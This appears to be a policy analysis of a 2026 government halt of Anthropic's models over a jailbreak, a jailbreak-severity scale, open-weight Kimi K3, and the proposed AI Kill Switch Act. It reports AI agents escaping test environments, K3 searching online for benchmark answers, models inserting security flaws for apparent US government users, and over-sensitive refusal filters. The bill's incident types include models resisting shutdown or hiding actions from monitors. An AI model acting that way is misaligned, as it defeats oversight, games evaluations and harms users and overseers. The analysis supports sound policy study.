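If a single narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a halt, Anthropic is probably right. The company says every safeguard now in use can be bypassed in some narrow way, and no developer is known to have released a capable model that nobody could jailbreak. A supporter of the order could answer that each halt would last only until the developer fixed the gap, but repeated halts could still make a model too unreliable for most hospitals and software companies. If somebody found a new narrow jailbreak 30 days after each return, and each fix took 18 days, the model would be out of use for 18 of every 48 days, more than a third of the time.

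Officials described a narrower standard, which required a jailbreak in a model at or above the level of Mythos. In June they thought only Anthropic's models met that description. Applied consistently, the standard would have left nearly every other model on sale.

That distinction was already weakening by the end of the month. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, and the general release followed on 9 July. Nobody had suspended GPT-5.6, and a delay of about two weeks is far from a halt on all releases, but the second leading developer to produce a model of this class also had to wait. As more companies reach the level of Mythos, a rule that began with one model will come to cover most new frontier models. Anthropic's claim was therefore exaggerated as a description of June 2026, but it may become accurate if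 the government keeps the same threshold while models improve.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Assessors score four factors and add up the points.

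*Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. *Breadth* is the number of targets or kinds of attack it works for. *Ease of weaponization* covers the effort and skill needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the final level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

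The table applies these tests to the Amazon report and to a hypothetical case. In the hypothetical case, a short prompt posted on a public forum gets Fable 5 to find unknown flaws in many banks' payment software and write working attacks, which no other available tool can do.

| | Amazon report | Invented bank jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, if all eight other models can do the same | Very high: even experts could not do this with other tools |
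| Breadth | Low: several flaws found, but only one exploit | High: many banks and many kinds of flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Low to moderate: several steps by hand | High: works at the first attempt |
| Discoverability | Fairly high: the request was simple | Highest: already public |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

In the invented case, a government would have good reason to suspend Fable 5 within the hour but no reason to suspend other models, since by assumption they cannot do what Fable 5 does. The Amazon report scores zero only because of tests that Anthropic ran itself. If the government had found that the jailbreak gave attackers even a modest advantage, the other three scores would count, and the simplicity of the request would raise the level. An outside body should therefore measure the capability gain before anyone relies on the score to keep a model on sale.

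A less obvious weakness, which matters more for a moratorium, is that the draft scores a jailbreak against what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have scored highly for finding the flaw before any other tool could, but would score zero for finding it today, because every security scanner now detects it. A zero makes sense for a flaw that people have had years to repair. But if five companies released models with the same dangerous skill, and one prompt unlocked all of them, each company could point out that its model added nothing to what the other four offered. Each jailbreak could then score zero even though the public was in much greater danger than before.

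The score measures how much worse one model makes things, which is what a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to suspend that model. But the case for a moratorium concerns the danger from the whole class, so a regulator would need to compare a world with all of those models to a world with none of them.

### The conditions for return

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were cleared to use it on 26 June. The approval covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so the government had in effect switched from screening users by birthplace to screening them by employer. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had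 evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and was satisfied with the safeguards.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also offered the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them.

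These conditions are sensible, but most did not require switching off the model. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and could have agreed to report malicious activity while Fable 5 stayed on sale. The suspension gave the company a strong reason to agree quickly. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the government had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate.

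The technical condition was the new filter, which stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can easily judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms.

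Tests of the filters that Fable 5 had at launch suggest that filtering could make the model considerably less useful in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93 per cent on graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 56 per cent, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The launch filters made much less difference on practical tasks for AI agents, where the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 22.0 per cent overall. Neither test measured the filter added in June, and exam questions in biology and chemistry are much more likely to set off a safeguard than most people's daily work.

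Moussouris, who had warned that any fix would hurt defenders, argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this one had. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so when the filter misclassifies their repair work as an attack, they have to use a weaker model. Moussouris also expects other American developers to make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar treatment, which would mean that the order continued to do harm after Lutnick lifted it.

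### What the shutdown cost

The harm caused by the 18-day suspension itself is poorly documented. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP and former security minister, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, some in the middle of important research. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allied countries' cyber defences. Politicians in France and Britain cited the episode as proof that their countries should not depend on American models, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) judged that the government's reversals did not benefit security and were bad for investors. But none of these accounts quantifies the losses, and some came from people with a political point to make.

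The suspension probably caused smaller losses than most future ones would. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. A moratorium on comparable models would have removed alternatives as well. Opus 4.8 itself would have been suspended if the moratorium had covered every model that reproduced the exploit.

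A milder order might have achieved nearly as much. The government could have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique and required it in the meantime to send more of the doubtful coding requests to Opus 4.8. That would have inconvenienced some programmers, but the hospitals and most other users would have kept the model they had. Sacks says Anthropic had the chance to fix the problem and turned it down. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no details, which is enough time to switch off a model but not to train a new filter. Both accounts may be true if Amodei refused in the morning to treat the report as serious and officials had lost patience by midday. Either way, the government went from a request to a worldwide shutdown in one day without first ordering a milder measure.

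## Kimi K3 and models that anyone can download

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user within hours, but nobody could have done the same with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights, the trained parameters, on 27 July, after which anyone with suitable computers could keep a copy permanently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement, reports that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat every other model in the company's tests.

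Some American companies already relied on Moonshot's earlier models. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Cursor used one to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash used another for its simpler work.

### What a ban could still reach

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Users can remove the safeguards, and copies can spread to private systems that nobody monitors.

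A government can still forbid the hosting, sale and official use of a model. But it can block later releases only if it has authority over the developer, and only China has authority over Moonshot.

A ban on hosting K3 would be useful even though anyone can download the model, because K3 is too large for most people to run themselves. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. Interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that K3 has to run on advanced AI chips in the cloud, almost all of them made by American firms. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to go through a cloud company, which a government can regulate.

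This advantage is unlikely to last. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A determined criminal can also rent chips under a false name, or from a company outside American control.

### What US officials considered and what they adopted

K3 revived several plans to restrict Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked earlier attempts. By July 2026, some of those officials had left and national security hawks had gained influence.

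| Measure | What it would do | What it would not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Require a licence, normally refused, to supply Moonshot with American chips, software and other controlled items | Copies of K3 that people already have |
| Official warning | Discourage companies from using Chinese models | Anyone willing to ignore it |
| Liability for hosts | Make American companies guarantee the security of the Chinese models they host, and pay if it fails | Foreign hosts |
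| Supply-chain rules | Bar businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies or hosting their models | Individuals who download a model |
| Procurement rules | Keep Chinese models out of government systems and contracts | Companies and people who do no government work |

The Entity List is a strange tool for this purpose because it controls what Americans send to a foreign company, while the worry about K3 is what they download from one. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the idea of putting export controls on imports puzzling. Axios' source expected a listing to cut off American access in practice, but much of that effect would probably come from companies' lawyers advising caution.

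The administration had been reluctant to use the list even before K3. In June an interagency panel approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the threat. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes him as saying that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for Chinese firms caught in large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

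As of early December, the government does not appear to have adopted any of the first four measures against K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concluded in September that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List in November, but Moonshot was not among them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) attributes the additions to the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips.

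Procurement rules are partly in force, though they predate K3. A defence bill in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Sharma (2026) writes that every restriction Congress had enacted by September worked through the government's own purchasing, and that a ban on downloads might not be lawful.

The White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued the biggest new measure, a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the rule restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under arms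 embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule does nothing about K3 itself, but it could slow K3's successors. *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) suggests that Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027.

### How dangerous K3 was

The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills while Moonshot was still the only company hosting it. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights came out. In 41 exercises on flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

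The testers also tried K3 on the company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to capture, which takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in earlier tests. This suggests that K3 is about five months behind the American models, though McGuire's estimate is closer to six.

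K3 captured the whole network in one of its ten attempts. Because the network had no active defenders, this shows only that K3 could take over small, weakly protected systems once it had a way in.

For an ordinary criminal, the gap may have been smaller than in these tests, because the testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American hosted models to measure their full ability. A customer would have to get past those safeguards, while K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

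K3 also showed signs of going rogue. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Reckless behavior like that of OpenAI's agents therefore does not seem to be limited to American companies or hosted models.

None of this made K3 as dangerous as Mythos, and an emergency ban in July would have been hard to justify on these results. More serious evidence came in October, when Epoch AI reported that a later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The European Systemic Risk Board had warned of this danger in July. Governments cannot withdraw the model now that its weights are public.

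### Removing hacking skills before release

Moonshot took a different approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying it did not want its open weights to extend the absolute limit of cyber ability.

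On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the cuts removed just a sixth of the improvement since July. The model still seems useful to programmers, because K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

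Moonshot could also argue that the release gave attackers little new. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7 per cent of the same hacking tasks. But like the draft scale for rating jailbreaks, that argument ignores the combined danger from all the models.

Filtering the training data is probably more durable than teaching a model to refuse. UK AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily, whereas they would have to teach the model a skill it never learned. A well-funded attacker could presumably do so. Still, filtering is one of the few measures that affect every copy of an open-weight model, including copies in countries that would ignore an American ban. Its main limitation is that the developer has to be willing, so a government that wanted more data removed would have to persuade Moonshot or Beijing.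 Removing more data might also make the model worse at repairing code.

### How long a halt could keep a skill scarce

If open-weight models trail hosted ones by L months, and a government halts a hosted model d months after its release, the halt can limit access to the model's skills for only about L − d months. After that, people can download a model with similar skills.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of L for general ability. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The 64-day figure is more relevant to a moratorium because it measures how long the skill was unavailable for download. The best American open-weight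 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer for hacking. In October, Lee and Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, 2026). UK AISI's earlier estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These estimates came before K3.1 Pro, so they may already be too long. However, *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap may be almost twice as long as public benchmarks show. This would happen if open-weight models did well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar ones.

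Suppose the government halts a hosted model one month after its release because of its hacking skill. If a downloadable model matches that skill six and a half months after the release, the halt keeps the skill scarce for about five and a half months. If a downloadable model matches it after 64 days, the skill stays scarce for about five weeks, or only a few days if the government waits two months to act.

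Five months would be valuable to defenders, but Anthropic's backlog of unreported flaws would have taken about 20 months to clear at its early pace. If the past lag of six to seven months holds, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it in October or early November. But UK AISI cautions that the past lag does not show whether open-weight developers can match Mythos's unusually large jump. If they can't, its skills will stay scarce for longer.

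A moratorium could lengthen the lag if open-weight developers learn from the models it removes. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. The accusation looks weak for Fable 5, which Anthropic released only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3 and had to switch off for about half of that time. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. Distillation from earlier Claude models is more plausible, and McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, a moratorium on hosted models would slow them too, and the skill would stay scarce for longer than the formula suggests.

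If they do not, a long moratorium could let open-weight models catch up while hosted models stopped improving. Within months, the best model available to the public might be one with no monitoring and removable safeguards, and customers would have good reason to switch to it. This problem is much less serious if the halt lasts only a few weeks or also covers new open-weight releases.

Only China could impose the second kind of halt on Moonshot, and it may have reasons to. Sharma reports that China was considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. According to InternetUA, China proposed in October to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. An American moratorium would be much easier to defend if these controls took effect and covered models like K3.1 Pro.

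### The case for controlling releases

A mistaken release is much harder to correct than a mistaken delay. A government that holds back a harmless model for three months deprives people of it only for that time, but a dangerous model, once released, remains a danger for as long as copies exist. This argument becomes stronger as models improve. On Moonshot's own test, the share of hacking tasks its models could solve rose from a third to four-fifths in about three months, even though the company had tried to limit the increase.

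The same reasoning applies to biology. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Protecting likely targets first, as the banks are trying to do, would not work well against such a threat.

But Amodei does not want a ban on open-weight models. He thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them. He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or hosted.

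*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, also opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommends gathering evidence about the models and weakening the companies that make them. When government testers asked for help with hacking and online scams, one DeepSeek model complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly every request. McGuire goes further than either and would bar American businesses from using Chinese models. He worries mainly about sabotage, citing evidence that such models are more likely to insert security flaws when their users appear to be US government employees. That is a good reason to keep the models out of sensitive systems, but a ban on business use would not stop a hacker abroad from using them.

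### The case against a ban

The best-known defence of open-weight models is an industry letter of 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 organisations, and Sharma put the total above 230 by September. The signatories argued that openness spreads the gains from AI more widely and may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe.

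Amodei replied on 27 July that he agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their tools. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is right that neither can be assumed. Defenders can scan their own code with the same model, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, who objects that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

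Both sides had money at stake. David Sacks accused the leading laboratories that sell hosted models of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei accepts that a ban would protect American AI companies but denies that this is his aim. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on.

A ban would hurt small firms most. Two days before the industry letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign rivals kept using the same models. They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The firms that signed had an obvious interest in avoiding a ban, but the effect they describe is hard to dispute, since law-abiding companies would comply with a ban that criminals would ignore.

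Relying on a few hosted models is also risky, as hospitals discovered when they lost Fable 5 in June. A copy of an open-weight model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms, goes bankrupt or receives a government order. After hosted models refused to help, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. If a moratorium switched off every comparable hosted model, open-weight copies would still work, which would weaken the moratorium but keep some essential services running.

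Even a ban with legal force would raise difficult questions about enforcement. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks what would happen to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a start-up that has substantially improved one. Covering every derivative would require officials to trace the origins of thousands of models, but if the rule covered only the original, people could easily evade it by retraining the model slightly. He would rather punish conduct, such as opening fraudulent accounts to copy a model or stealing trade secrets. He is also a partner in a firm that invests in AI, but the questions are difficult regardless. But punishment would come after the harm, and the people who caused it may be in countries that will not extradite them.

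Mandatory testing before release has the broadest support of any proposal. A proposal in Just Security would allow any model, including Chinese ones, into the American market once it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. China could hardly object in principle, because it already screens models, including foreign ones, before its public can use them.

Moonshot's releases leave little time for such tests. It offered K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12. The British and American testers produced a preliminary result during K3's 11 days. If they had found abilities like those of Mythos, they could have warned defenders and cloud companies before the weights came out, but they had no power to make Moonshot wait. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not cover open-weight models. A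 rule that applied the same tests to open and closed models, and gave testers several weeks, would do more to limit the risk from the next model like K3 than a ban on the copies already in circulation, provided that Beijing agreed to enforce the delay.

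## The AI Kill Switch Act and other powers to stop one model

Testing before release will not catch every fault, and a government needs legal power to stop a hosted model that is already on sale. In June 2026 the US government had to rely on export law for that power. On 23 July, Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would grant it directly. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

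### What the bill would do

The US House bill would cover only companies that offer an AI system to third parties through a hosted or similar service, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and developed the system with computing that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days and update the definitions every year.

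Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after any of four kinds of incident:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
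- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or during "other structured testing".

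Only the second kind requires any damage. In *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but in Lieu's draft an unintended goal is enough. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone is hurt. Trivial misbehaviour could also lead to an emergency order, so the requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident matters a great deal. The bill lists milder measures than a shutdown, but CISA need only consider them when it writes the rules.

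A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

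Fines would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would equal about two weeks' revenue for a company that earned $500 million a year from its models. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than the maximum daily fine. The largest developers may face a more serious threat from the bill's other remedy, under which the Secretary would ask the Attorney General to sue.

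These details come from Lieu's draft of 13 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) gives the same thresholds, deadlines and fines for the version that Lieu introduced, and quotes the same exclusion for testing. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise, a member would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better then, because House Democrats will control the agenda and have elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post.

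### Three test cases

Suppose an AI agent loses $150 million by placing trades that nobody intended. The loss exceeds the damage threshold, so the incident would probably count if "economic damages" include trading losses. The draft does not define the term, and other traders' gains often offset such losses. A market crash might not count if each agent involved did what its operator intended.

The order could go to the company that provided the model, or to a broker that offered it to customers and earned enough from it. It could not go to a hedge fund that traded only for itself, because the fund would not be offering the model to third parties. A proportionate order might suspend only the use of the model to place trades. But because the company would have 15 days to report the incident and a crash may be over in minutes, circuit breakers would have to deal with the first crash, though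 the bill could help prevent a second.

The July break-in at Hugging Face helped to inspire the bill but is a harder case. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the break-in and the June suspension of Anthropic's models, but the bill's text fits neither incident well. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, which the bill excludes. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the agents left their controlled environment, but the exclusion for "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment. The model that did most of the damage was also a prototype that OpenAI had not offered to anyone, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties.

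The bill may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, because OpenAI released it in 2026 and it therefore earned nothing in 2025. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover any new model until the calendar year after its release at the earliest. If the test applies to all of a company's large models together, OpenAI would presumably meet it. The second reading makes more sense, but the draft's wording, "such technology", allows either.

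The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Fable 5 either, because that order was based on a fear of misuse, not on any of the four kinds of incident. The administration would still have needed export law.

In the last case, criminals run a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on their own servers. They would not be a covered company, because they would not offer the model to others or earn $500 million from it. An order to the developer could shut down only the developer's hosted service. An American cloud company that sold access to the model might have to stop, but only if it earned enough from those sales.

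Read strictly, the duty to maintain a shutdown capability might forbid large American developers to publish a model's weights, since they could not shut down the copies. Under the draft, CISA would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, but the draft does not specify what CISA should conclude. CISA would therefore have 90 days to decide a question on which Congress and the industry remain divided.

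### What an order would leave running

The Secretary can use the emergency power only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The government could not issue an order if it had good evidence of danger but no incident had occurred. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but the draft mentions credible risk only in its guidance on the measures that companies should be able to take.

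An order would also bind only "the covered entity at issue". Suppose a model from one company caused a disaster, and tests then found the same fault in models from four others. The Secretary could not order those four companies to do anything until each had an incident of its own, and the test results would not count as incidents because they came from structured testing. This is a serious gap, because a shared fault is the strongest case for a moratorium. A halt covering all the affected companies would need another law.

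The draft also sets no end date and no test for restarting. Once the 48-hour and 60-day deadlines had passed, a company that had repaired its model would have no stated way to get the order lifted. Anthropic was in a similar position in June. Congress could fix this by requiring each order to specify the fault and the evidence of repair that would end the halt, and to expire after a set period unless the Secretary renewed it.

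Even a complete shutdown of the model might not stop an agent's work. Orders the agent has already sent to an exchange, for example, may still go through. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. The bill's measures cover the model and access to it, but not the servers, chips or power.

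### Powers that already exist

President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked officials to design a voluntary scheme with developers. The scheme would let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The order states that the section on this scheme does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order's firmest provision tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. According to Perez, the order divides AI security work among five senior officials without naming a lead, and none of them was involved when the government stopped Anthropic's models ten days later.

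The White House completed a framework for these reviews in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot easily tell what happens when a review finds a serious problem.

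Voluntary arrangements can still delay a release. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest, although no law required it to. But this works only with companies that want the government's goodwill, and one of Axios' sources doubted that Chinese developers care about it. A review before release also gives officials no power over a model that goes wrong afterwards. The September accord between the president and six companies does not provide that power either, because it does not mention halting a system.

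The European Union has a stronger power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

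The Commission can act before an incident, so this power is more useful than the American bill when testing reveals a danger. Like the bill, though, it deals with one provider at a time and would do little about downloaded copies. The Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or an equivalent, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press it.

### What was missing when nobody stopped a harmful system

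Perez surveyed forty laws, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He checked whether each one let an authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required systems to be built so that someone could halt them. Only seven contained a binding requirement of any of these kinds. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The other four mostly restrict a service or its use. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

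The total of forty includes 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots, which makes such rules look slightly scarcer than they are. Counting those 13 laws as one would give seven out of 28, still only a quarter. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or release, but not for halting a model that is already running.

Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers, following instructions Perez had fixed beforehand. He resolved their disagreements under a set procedure and decided the hardest cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

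In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Automatic cut-offs stopped only 32 of the other 241 systems. Companies withdrew 76, and regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the remaining 133.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 incidents. In 340 cases, somebody had the means and did not use them. The other 632 could have been stopped, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. The table divides the incidents by how independently the system acted.

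| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces output only | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Acts as an agent | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Overall, the missing element was legal in 506 cases and technical in 126, which seems to support giving governments more power. But for agents, the systems most like a rogue model, it was technical in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that the Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a working shutdown could matter more than the Secretary's power to order one. The evidence is limited, because only six of those 30 systems were software agents and most of the rest were vehicles or robots. Perez found only two incidents in the whole set in which a system resisted being stopped.

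The 80 per cent figure is also uncertain. If somebody quietly stops a system before it does harm, the incident may never reach the database, and Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also used a rule that classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the number of legal gaps. The study is good evidence that companies and governments often lack clear authority to stop a harmful system, but much weaker evidence of exactly how often.

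### Objections to a shutdown power

A president could use a shutdown power against a company that had displeased the administration, as critics suspected in June. The bill offers some protection, since the Secretary would have to identify a defined incident, consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But all three officials serve the president, and the Secretary would not need the other two to agree. The definition of loss of control is also loose enough to cover much ordinary misbehaviour. The bill exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was fair.

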